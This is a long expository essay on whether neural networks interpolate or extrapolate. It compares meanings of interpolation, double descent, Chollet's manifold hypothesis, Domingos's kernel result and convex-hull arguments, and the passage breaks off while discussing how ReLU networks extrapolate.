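# Is deep learning high-dimensional interpolation? The argument, and the test of combinatorial problems

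## What "interpolation" means, and why it matters which meaning is used

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers disagree about what such a network does with an input that was not in its training data. One common account is that it interpolates, filling the gaps between its training examples as a smooth curve fills the gaps between plotted points. Some critics reply that "interpolation" has no useful meaning in spaces of many dimensions. Others hold that networks learn procedures, something like small programs, that still work far from the examples. The answer affects where one should trust a network. If networks interpolate, they should work well for photographs and speech, and badly for logic or scheduling, where a small change to the question can overturn the answer.

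Part of the disagreement is over what "interpolation" means. Writers use the word for at least four different things, and a network can do one of them without doing the others.

### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A network that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, can take a 28-by-28-pixel picture as a list of 784 brightness values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer gives a score for each of the ten digits. Changing the weights changes the function. Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

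Training adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. François Chollet and Matthew Watson's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example with one weight. The weight is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 would increase the loss to 0.6, while lowering it to 0.25 would reduce the loss to 0.4, so the weight should go down. The computer uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient), adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this until the loss is low.

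A network's training error is its error on the examples used to train it, and its test error is its error on fresh examples. It generalises if both are low. Standard theory assumes that the fresh examples come from the same source as the training data. Inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution.

Two geometric ideas, smoothness and distance, recur in the dispute. A function is smooth if small changes to the input make only small changes to the output. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, but that alone rules out little, since a continuous function can still be very steep. Each picture is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squares of their pixel differences. Intuition from three dimensions is a poor guide to such a space, where a million examples leave nearly all of the volume empty.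 Halving the width of an ordinary cube leaves an eighth of its volume, but in 100 dimensions it leaves less than one part in 10³⁰.

### Four meanings on five points

Suppose a tap has a lever that swings through half a circle. Someone measures the flow at five evenly spaced positions, numbered 0 to 4, and gets 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 litres a minute. The flow is the square of the position number, but a learner given only these measurements does not know that.

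Statisticians usually mean *exact fitting*: driving the error on the training examples to zero. Any curve through all five points will do. With $t$ for the position, $t^2$ qualifies, and so does

$$t^2 + c\,t(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)(t-4)$$

for every value of $c$, because the added term vanishes at each measured position. At position 1.5 the plain square gives 2.25 litres. With $c = 10$ the longer formula gives minus 11.8. Both curves interpolate in this sense. The usage confuses people often enough that the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) carries an apology to readers who came looking for the ordinary drawing of curves through points.

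A geometer's meaning concerns the new input and ignores the curve. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation when the new input lies inside the *convex hull* of the training inputs, that is, when some average of those inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to one, reaches it. Position 1.5 lies between 0 and 4, so it is inside. Position 5 is outside. But suppose the learner receives a camera's reading of the lever's tip, one number for its horizontal place and one for its vertical place. The five examples now sit on an arc, and their hull is a polygon with five corners. At position 1.5 the tip lies on the arc, just beyond the polygon's edge. The same lever in the same place has moved from inside to outside because someone wrote the input down differently. (With realistic amounts of data in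 more than about a hundred dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues argue, nearly every new input falls outside.)

*Local averaging* is a way of computing the answer. The learner takes a weighted average of the answers at nearby training examples:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the training inputs and answers, and $K$ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If the kernel is one divided by the distance, and only the two nearest examples are used, the prediction at position 1.5 is 2.5 litres. At a measured position, the weight on that example becomes infinite and the formula gives the measured flow, so this rule also fits the training data exactly. At position 5 it gives about 13.7, where the true rule gives 25. Non-negative weights cannot give a prediction above 16, the largest answer in the training set. *Fit without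 fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes rules of this family that fit noisy data exactly and still predict about as well as any method can, given enough data.

Defenders of the interpolation account usually have the fourth meaning, *manifold interpolation*, in mind. They suppose that natural data lie on a *latent manifold*, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. In the lever example, the manifold is the arc that the lever's tip traces in the camera's coordinates. The straight line between positions 1 and 2 passes through points the tip can never reach, whereas every point on the arc between them is a real lever position. Manifold interpolation predicts a new case from its neighbours along the arc. Similarly, averaging the pixels of two digits usually doesn't give a valid digit, according to *Deep Learning with Python*, but a chain of small deformations can turn one into the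 other with something digit-like at every stage. If the lever swung through almost a full circle, its two end positions, with flows of 0 and 16, would be close together in the camera's coordinates. Averaging over neighbours in the plane would then mix the two flows, which averaging along the arc would avoid. However, a network has to learn the arc from the data, and how well it does so is an empirical question.

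### Exact fitting leaves the dispute open

Much of the theoretical literature on "interpolation" concerns exact fitting, largely because of two findings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) report the first in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an update of a 2016 paper. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy both times. On test pictures it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of 1.2 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

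Before this experiment, one could think that networks generalise because they cannot memorise. The experiment ruled this out, and the network reached 85.75% with the usual safeguards against memorising switched off. But the experiment does not favour either side here. Random labels have no surface to follow and no rule to find, so either kind of learner would have to memorise them and would fail on the test.

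The second finding is that test error can fall again when a model grows beyond the size needed to fit its training data exactly. Textbooks taught that test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the model has enough freedom to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained a simple two-layer model on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of adjustable parameters. Near 10,000 parameters, just enough for an exact fit, the model had no predictive ability. With more parameters, test error fell a second time, to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in ordinary two-layer networks and ensembles of decision trees.

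Their explanation depends on which exact fit the training picks. At the threshold there is essentially only one, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every point. A larger model has many exact fits, and some may be smoother. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random components and then with 4,000, a measure of the curve's roughness fell from about 695 to 159.

The tap example shows how such a choice can work. Among polynomials up to the fifth degree, the exact fits are the family with the free number $c$. Gradient descent that starts with all the coefficients at zero ends at the exact fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum, which here means $c \approx 0.011$. That curve is very near the rule between the points, predicting 2.23 litres at position 1.5, where the rule gives 2.25. It departs from the rule beyond them, predicting 26.4 litres instead of 25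 at position 5 and about 140 instead of 64 at position 8.

Fitting wrong labels can also do little harm. Belkin considers a triangle, or its counterpart in $d$ dimensions, with a wrong label at one corner and linear interpolation between the corners. The wrong answers stay within a half-size copy of the shape at that corner. This copy takes up $1/2^d$ of the original's volume.

Later work has made both findings look less peculiar to deep learning. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on its higher powers, fits pure noise perfectly and still describes structured data sensibly. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that theorists understand about 95% of double descent, while the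 question of when fitting noise is harmless remains open. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says a complete theory of double descent in deep networks "remains elusive". Double descent also does not mean that larger models are always better. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the essential question is which exact fit the training procedure produces.

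The usual answer is "the simplest", and here the theory does touch the dispute. Belkin takes simple to mean smooth. Wilson takes it to mean short to describe, and relies on a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for errors between 0 and 1:

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $P(h)$ is a weight assigned to the function $h$ before seeing the data, larger for functions with shorter descriptions. A huge network can therefore have a good guarantee if what it has learned compresses well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have large weights, which is an assumption about the problem that the mathematics does not supply. They also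 point out that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to smoothness. For the tap, it hardly matters whether we prefer smooth functions or ones with short descriptions, since $t^2$ is both. The two preferences conflict when a rule is short to state but far from smooth. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones.

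Exact fitting may not describe the systems people now argue about. Wilson notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than data.

### Combinatorial problems

Image recognition suits the interpolation account because similar pictures mostly share a label. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 if a few of its pixels are brightened. A *combinatorial problem* involves discrete choices, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the problem's size. In many such problems, inputs that differ only slightly don't reliably share an answer.

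Consider a logic formula built from clauses, where the task is to say whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause:

(A or B) and (not-A or B) and (A or not-B) and (not-A or C)

Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Changing the last clause to (not-A or not-B) makes it unsatisfiable, because each of the four clauses then excludes a different one of the four ways of setting A and B. The two formulas differ in only one place but have opposite answers. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and no known general method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

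The contrast between images and formulas is one of degree. A formula with few clauses and many variables usually stays satisfiable when one clause changes, and two nearly identical images on the border between a 4 and a 9 may have different labels. Combinatorial problems are a hard test because the similarity of two written instances can be a very poor guide to whether they have the same answer.

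### Which new inputs should a network get right?

All sides expect a network to succeed on a new photograph of a cat or the lever at position 1.5, but they disagree about position 50. People who think that networks interpolate along a manifold expect failure there, because no training example lies anywhere near. People who think that networks learn procedures expect success, provided that training produced squaring and not another function that matches it from 0 to 4. They disagree in the same way about sums with more digits than any in the training data. The altered formula, by contrast, has a close neighbour in the training set with a different answer. A network that interpolates should therefore get it wrong, unless the training data are dense enough to mark the boundary or the network has learned a representation that places the two formulas far apart. A network that has learned a procedure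 for checking clauses should get it right. Balestriero and colleagues deny that being inside or outside the convex hull is any guide to accuracy, so on their view accuracy should not drop at its edge.

Defenders of both main accounts can explain away results that seem to count against them. If a network succeeds on inputs far from its training data, a defender of interpolation can reply that the inputs were close in the network's own representation. If the network fails, a defender of learned procedures can reply that it learned a faulty procedure. A fair test therefore requires fixing the measure of distance, or writing down the supposed procedure, before seeing the network's answers, and then checking which of the new inputs it gets right.

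## The view that networks interpolate on a learned surface

The fullest case for manifold interpolation is in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*. Its first author is François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building networks. Chollet begins with the data because he thinks networks' ability to generalise comes mostly from how information in the world is organised, and much less from the networks themselves.

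### Chollet's argument

A 28-by-28 picture with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Almost all of them look like static. Chollet argues that chains of small deformations connect the few that look like handwritten digits, and concludes that these few form a surface with far fewer than 784 dimensions. Roughly speaking, each dimension is one way in which a digit can vary, such as its slant or the thickness of its strokes. The *manifold hypothesis* extends this claim to all natural data. Chollet's examples are faces, the shapes of trees, the sounds of the voice "and even natural language".

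Each layer of the network applies a simple continuous transformation, which can stretch or bend the space but cannot tear it. Chollet compares this process to uncrumpling a ball of paper. Two spots that touch inside the ball may be far apart on the sheet, so distance measured straight through the ball is misleading. Once the sheet is flat, the two distances match, and the network can safely base a prediction on nearby points. For the tap seen through a camera, flattening would turn the arc traced by the lever's tip back into a line of lever positions.

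Gradient descent does the flattening gradually. At first the network fits nothing, and if training goes on long enough it memorises its examples. Somewhere in between, Chollet says, it roughly follows the surface of the data, and at that point it generalises. This is doubtful as he states it, because memorising the examples need not end generalisation. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels fitted all of them and still did well on new pictures. But the argument only needs the finished network to vary smoothly along the surface from one example to the next.

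It also needs enough examples. Chollet asks for a "dense sampling", meaning training data that cover the whole surface, especially near the boundaries between classes. The number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If we divide each dimension into ten steps and want one example in every cell of the grid, a two-dimensional surface needs 100 examples, a ten-dimensional one needs ten billion, and the full space of pictures needs 10⁷⁸⁴. Dense sampling would therefore be infeasible if the manifold hypothesis were false.

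A small experiment in the book shows the importance of the distance that the network learns. Chollet trains one network on digit pictures with 784 columns of random noise attached, and another on the same pictures with 784 columns of zeros attached. The noise lowers accuracy on fresh pictures by about one percentage point. He attributes the drop to chance correlations between the noise and the labels. The small size of the drop strikes me as more telling. Half of the input is now noise, so the data no longer lie near a thin surface in the raw input space, yet the network mostly learns to ignore the noise.

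Chollet calls this kind of success *local generalization* and thinks there is more to intelligence. In *Deep Learning with Python* he imagines training a network to choose launch parameters that land a rocket on the moon. The network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas engineers who understand physics can work out an answer and succeed in one or a few attempts. In his view, networks can only interpolate, while people can also reason and form abstractions.

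### Language models as databases

Text seems a harder case than pictures, since there is nothing halfway between two words. Language models get around this by turning each *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chollet starts his account with Word2Vec, a system built at Google in 2013 that gave similar embeddings to words that often occur together. Its makers noticed that subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Adding a fixed list of numbers therefore worked like a function that changes a word's gender, although nobody had trained the system to do this.

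The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, repeats a similar process over many layers. Its central operation, attention, gives each token a new embedding by mixing the embeddings of tokens in the text, with more weight on those already similar to its own. This resembles the local averaging formula, but it mixes tokens from the current text rather than training examples, so attention alone doesn't show that a model interpolates between the texts it was trained on. Chollet's claim is about the space of meanings that training builds through attention.

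Chollet describes the trained model as "a continuous, interpolative kind of database" in which a prompt works as an address. If someone asks for a pirate-style explanation of how to sort a list in Python, the model retrieves the knowledge about sorting and applies a stored style change. Asking for a buccaneer's style instead leads to a nearby address and a slightly different answer. Because the database is continuous, users can also retrieve points between the stored items. Some of these are useful generalisations and others are false. Chollet uses this to explain why language models tend to make things up.

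The database also holds what Chollet calls vector programs, such as one that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare, and a large model may contain millions of them. His view is closer to his opponents' than the word "interpolation" suggests, since both sides accept that networks store something like procedures. He adds that these procedures are smooth approximations that work for some inputs and fail for others, and that a model can retrieve them but cannot combine them into a new program when a new problem requires one.

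One of Chollet's examples comes from the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When asked whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the familiar trick question with equal weights. It seems to have retrieved that answer. Later models got the question right, which Chollet attributes to people supplying corrected answers. He may be right, but testing whether a model retrieves an answer or works it out requires new variants of the question, because a model could answer a famous question correctly either way.

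### Why most programs should be out of reach

Chollet claims that "most programs can't be expressed as deep-learning models". For many tasks, he argues, no network of reasonable size exists, and for others one exists but training cannot find it, because the required transformation is too complex or the right data are missing. He applies this to digit addition and sorting. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length, but he says a network needs a huge amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained on even more data to sort ten.

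Sorting is a continuous function, since a small change to the numbers in a list makes only a small change to the sorted list. A network can compute it exactly. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, let $r$ be $a-b$ with negative results replaced by zero, a step that many networks use. The larger number is then $b+r$ and the smaller is $a-r$. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 3, $r$ is 2, and if they are swapped, $r$ is 0. Both orders give 5 as the larger number and 3 as the smaller. Ten such comparisons in a suitable order sort any five numbers.

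So continuity cannot be what stops a network from sorting. Chollet partly concedes the general point when he writes that one could embed discrete programs in continuous surfaces, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. The rest of the claim is about learning. Experiments have to determine whether gradient descent finds the exact procedure from examples and whether the result still works on longer lists.

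### Brains as interpolators

Chollet separates reasoning from interpolation in people, whereas Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) extend the interpolation account to brains in *Direct Fit to Nature*. They start from evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of why a design works. In the same way, they argue, adjusting millions of connections over millions of observations can produce a system that copes with the real world without learning simple rules that a person could read. If the system has sampled the world densely enough, most new situations fall between familiar ones, so it can interpolate without discovering the causes behind them. *Direct Fit to Nature* warns that researchers mistake the products of "mindless" optimisation for elegant design.

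Some later work on vision supports Hasson and colleagues. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concludes from simulations that direct fitting is a viable way to learn to see. It argues that, with enough data, the fitted representations come to approximate the objects and scenes that produce the images on the retina. The simulations fall well short of showing that chicks learn this way, let alone that people reason this way, and object recognition is where one would expect the manifold picture to work best. Still, if Hasson and colleagues are right, much of human competence is interpolation too, which is awkward for anyone who uses "it only interpolates" as a criticism.

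### A sum over the training examples

The best-known mathematical support comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples and adding up their contributions. Domingos proved that a network trained by gradient descent with very small steps can be written in a similar form:

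$$f(x) = b(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,K(x,x_i)$$

$$K(x,x_i) = \int_0^T \nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_t(x_i)\,dt$$

$f(x)$ is the trained network's output for a new input $x$, $b(x)$ is its output before training, and the $x_i$ are the $n$ training inputs. The gradient $\nabla_w f_t(x)$ lists, for each weight, how much a slight increase in that weight would change the output for $x$ at time $t$ in training. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two of these lists and adds the results. It is large and positive when the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs. The integral adds up the dot products from the start of training to its end at time $T$, giving the *path kernel* $K$. The coefficient $a_i(x)$ measures how strongly training pushed the output for example $i$ upwards, averaged over training, with more weight on the moments when $x$ and $x_i$ were most alike.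 With squared error, the push is proportional to how far the output still falls short of the correct answer.

In the proof, each training example shifts the weights at every step along its gradient, in proportion to its error. A shift in the weights changes the output for $x$ by the dot product of that shift with the gradient for $x$. Adding these changes over all examples and steps gives the formula.

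Domingos describes a network's weights as a superposition of its training examples. He thinks this result explains why networks often seem to replay their training data and why they become unreliable far from it. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. However, similarity under the path kernel can differ greatly from closeness in the input. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave are all close together by this measure, however far apart they are in the input.

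The formula allows perfect extrapolation. Take a model of the tap with a single weight, $f(t) = w\,t^2$, where $w$ starts at zero, and train it on one measurement, 4 litres at position 2. The gradient is $t^2$, which is 4 at position 2 and 2,500 at position 50, so any step that raises the prediction at position 2 by one litre raises the prediction at position 50 by 625 litres. Training raises the prediction at position 2 from 0 to 4 and the prediction at position 50 from 0 to 2,500, which is correct. The formula holds exactly even though position 50 is far from position 2, the only training example. The model succeeds because someone built the right feature, $t^2$, into it.

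*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) reports experiments in which networks solved the task perfectly in simple cases, and the kernel helped to explain their predictions. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on inputs too different from the training data. The same theorem covers the successes and the failures, so on its own it cannot predict which will occur.

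### What the formula leaves unexplained

In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients $a_i$ are fixed after training. In Domingos's formula they change with the new input, as he acknowledges in a remark. If they could change freely, the formula would be empty, because it could represent any function $f$. We could pick one training example $x_1$ with a non-zero kernel value $K(x,x_1)$, set its coefficient to $(f(x)-b(x))/K(x,x_1)$, and set the others to zero. The derivation does restrict the coefficients, but Courtois and colleagues still find their dependence on the input hard to interpret. They point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

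The more serious objection is that the measure of similarity itself depends on the training data, because the kernel's gradients come from the network as it trains. The formula applies to any differentiable model trained in this way, including one that has learned an exact procedure. It shows that training examples shaped the answer, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't explain why the learned similarity should work for new cases.

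Recent work makes this plainer. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to training methods that people actually use, including random batches of examples and Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. Their versions describe the network's average output, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. (The proofs assume smooth functions, so networks that replace negative values with zero satisfy the conditions only piece by piece.)

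They also tracked how the kernel changed as a network learned to separate points on a circle from points inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes. When nearness was measured by the similarity of the network's gradients, the share of neighbours with the chosen point's label rose steadily during training, until most had it. This is feature learning, and it is hard to reconcile with Domingos's doubts about new representations. Guo and colleagues also note that the best practical networks clearly outperform kernel methods based on random, untrained networks. Much of the networks' success therefore seems to come from how the kernel changes.

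Guo and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar inputs favour the interpolation account more directly. They trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted each picture according to its gradient. The five trained digits formed separate clusters, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 did not. In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Letters showed little similarity to any digit. They conclude that the network mainly memorises and interpolates.

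The cluster result is weaker evidence than it looks, because training never rewarded the network for telling a 5 from a 6. A network with an excellent procedure for recognizing 0 to 4 might produce the same plot. Guo and colleagues found a clearer mechanism in a smaller experiment, where they trained a six-unit network on the line $y = 2x+1$ using inputs from 0 to 1.98. When one unit switched on only above 2, training never adjusted it, and it disturbed predictions beyond that point. When all six units switched on within the training range, the test error fell steadily. Distance from the training data mattered because it activated an untrained part of the network.

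### Do natural data lie on a smooth surface?

Chollet writes of the manifold hypothesis that "as far as we know, it's accurate". The case is reasonable for digits, but his main illustration is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows digits morphing smoothly into one another, and according to the caption in Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, code from a later chapter of the book generated it. A network that generates images is continuous by construction, so it produces smooth transitions whether or not real digits lie on a smooth surface. The picture does show that points between digits can also look like digits.

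A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it is allowed to bend sharply enough, so a meaningful test of the manifold hypothesis has to limit the bending. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) devised such a test in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* and applied it to the tokens of the language models GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen token. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the points are spread evenly along a thread, and quadruples it if they are spread evenly over a sheet. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the count rises in a straight line whose slope is the number of dimensions. The slope is about 53 around the token "#" in GPT2. A significant change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a looser structure, like a thread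 with some thickness, which looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. In that structure, the slope can fall with distance but cannot rise.

All four models failed the first test at some tokens, and all but Pythia6.9B also failed the second. The irregular tokens were mostly word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts containing these tokens to give less stable answers, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities persist in a typical Transformer's output.

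These results count against a strict manifold hypothesis for token embeddings, unless the surface bends very sharply. They weaken Chollet's wider argument less, because a language model never receives an input halfway between two tokens. It has to generalise to new texts, whose representations in later layers could be arranged more smoothly. Interpolation might also work on a surface with a few kinks, as long as most neighbours still call for similar answers. But the claim that natural language as a whole lies on a smooth, low-dimensional surface goes well beyond this evidence.

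### What the view predicts

Chollet's claims concern a network with fixed weights that answers directly. He makes an exception for systems that search through possible solutions or adjust their weights while working on a problem, and he counts some uses of chain of thought as search. Tests of such systems therefore bear on his view less directly. For a network without these aids, the view predicts the following:

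1. Accuracy depends on how densely the training data cover the surface around a new input, and it falls quickly outside the covered region. High accuracy far from all the examples, by a measure of distance chosen in advance, would count against this.
2. Familiarity matters more than difficulty. Chollet writes that success has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity", so models should fail on easy problems of a truly new kind.
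3. Larger models and more data help by covering more cases. They do not remove the weakness on new kinds of problem.
4. When neighbouring inputs often have different answers, a network needs examples close to nearly every boundary. For many combinatorial problems, that would take an impossible amount of data.
5. A network trained on a discrete procedure such as sorting comes close without becoming exact, makes more mistakes on rarer inputs, and fails on longer ones.
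6. Models do badly when a problem requires a new combination of procedures that they can already carry out one at a time.
7. Changes that leave a problem's logic alone, such as new names or different wording, can still spoil the answer.
8. Researchers who look inside a trained network should find smooth approximations tied to familiar cases. An exact, reusable algorithm that also works on inputs unlike the training data would be strong evidence for the rival view.

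## The view that every prediction in high dimension is extrapolation

Chollet's account requires new inputs to fall between training inputs. This almost never happens in more than about a hundred dimensions under the convex-hull definition of Balestriero and colleagues, so current networks are almost always extrapolating. Since many of them work very well, extrapolation in this sense can't explain why a network fails.

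Others had made parts of this argument before. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that a learner must extrapolate when the data have many intrinsic dimensions, even if old and new examples come from the same source.

### How many examples it takes

The mathematical core is a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point almost surely lies outside the convex hull of $N$ earlier ones if

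$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 100$, the formula gives $2^{50}/100$, or about ten trillion points. ImageNet has a little over a million training pictures. For a small digit picture, which has 784 dimensions, the formula gives about $10^{115}$ points.

The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of it is in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, so a typical new point has very little of the ball beyond it.

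Balestriero and colleagues also state the converse, that a new point almost surely lands inside the hull once the sample passes the threshold. This seems wrong. A flat slice through the new point, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts a cap off the ball. If no training point lies in that cap, the new point is outside the hull. In 100 dimensions, for a point at the median distance from the centre, the cap holds less than one part in $10^{93}$ of the volume, so ten trillion training points would almost certainly all fall outside it. The threshold is roughly where *some* point of the sample first falls inside the hull of the others. The correction strengthens their case, because a typical new point needs far more than ten trillion examples around it.

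### Curves, pixels and learned features

Photographs do not fill a ball evenly, and the manifold hypothesis holds that they lie near a low-dimensional surface. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such structure reduces the number of training points needed for a given chance that a new point lands inside the hull. In an extreme case, a one-dimensional curve winding through a space of many dimensions, the number still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. When they instead put the data on a flat four-dimensional sheet and enlarged the space around it, the number stayed the same.

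A circle shows why curvature matters. Suppose we have a million evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. All the remaining points on the circle lie outside their hull, but by no more than about five trillionths. The hull test classifies these points the same way as a point far outside the circle.

For real pictures, the team kept only a central patch, or a blurred and shrunken copy, and varied the number of pixel values. The share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as that number grew, and became negligible long before they reached the full picture. They then looked at the 512 features computed by ResNet-18, a standard image network, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. This table gives the percentage of test pictures inside the hull:

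| Pictures | Pretrained, 10 features | Pretrained, 20 | Pretrained, 30 | Untrained network, 30 | Random mixtures of pixels, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR | 92 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Dropping some of a point's coordinates never moves it outside the hull, so the shares for all 512 features cannot be higher. The last column shows that training does not increase the share of pictures inside the hull. On ImageNet, 22% of the test pictures are inside the hull with random mixtures of pixels and 1% with trained features, although the trained features are far more useful for recognising objects.

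Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test picture lies outside the convex hull of its training set. The CIFAR-10 test pictures were also outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer near the end of a trained network. The farthest CIFAR-10 picture was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away, whereas random points would lie much farther out. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation to something unrelated, such as a network trained on shoes classifying liver scans.

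Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report a follow-up experiment that moved each CIFAR-10 test picture to the nearest point of the hull. Accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, whereas it should have held steady or improved if being inside the hull were an advantage. The nearest point is a weighted average of training pictures, and most of these averages are too blurred for a person to classify either, so the hull is a poor model of what counts as familiar.

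### Does the manifold reply save interpolation?

Chollet replies that the relevant interpolation runs along the latent manifold, so the hull doesn't matter. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both accounts are probably right, since a prediction can lie outside the hull and still be close to interpolation along the manifold, as in the circle example.

But the reply can be tested only if someone specifies the surface before seeing the network's outputs. *Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) leaves little to test because it treats both interpolation and extrapolation as "manifold traversal".

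Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, made the most direct attempt. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and froze them. Using only the training pictures, he then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input in a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it, on the 128 values in each frozen network's last hidden layer. He fed the rebuilt values back into the frozen network to check whether it still classified test pictures accurately. A middle layer of eight numbers was enough to preserve accuracy, and sometimes four were enough. In that smaller space, most test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, and more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

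This answers the claim that no such space exists, but it has two weaknesses. First, reducing the number of dimensions can create the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Every method lost that information, and the two-dimensional versions were skewed towards interpolation. Second, the test uses the last hidden layer, where the network has already done most of the sorting into ten classes, and ten clusters fit easily into a few dimensions. An image that the network misclassifies as a 4 may also lie well inside the hull.

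Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relation between the share of test pictures inside the hull and accuracy. Closeness to training examples was a better predictor. The nearer a test picture was to the training set, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and the effect was stronger in better networks. Chollet's claim is testable when stated in terms of closeness, and it held for these simple image networks. Stating it that way also means accepting the main point of Balestriero and colleagues, who wanted to show that the hull is a bad predictor of accuracy and called for better geometric definitions.

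So the title *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* is true under the paper's definition of extrapolation, but it is little help in predicting whether a network will handle lever position 50. It is more useful to look at how networks behave far from their training data.

### Straight lines and constants

Many networks are built from units that replace negative values with zero, called ReLUs. Each unit is either off or passes its input on unchanged in shape, so the whole network is a patchwork of flat pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed what happens when one walks away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$. For a very wide two-layer network trained in small steps, they proved that

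$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $t$ is the distance moved, $h$ is a further step and $\beta_v$ is a fixed slope for that direction, so the network's output becomes a straight line along it. In experiments with other depths and widths, this often happened almost as soon as the input left the training range.

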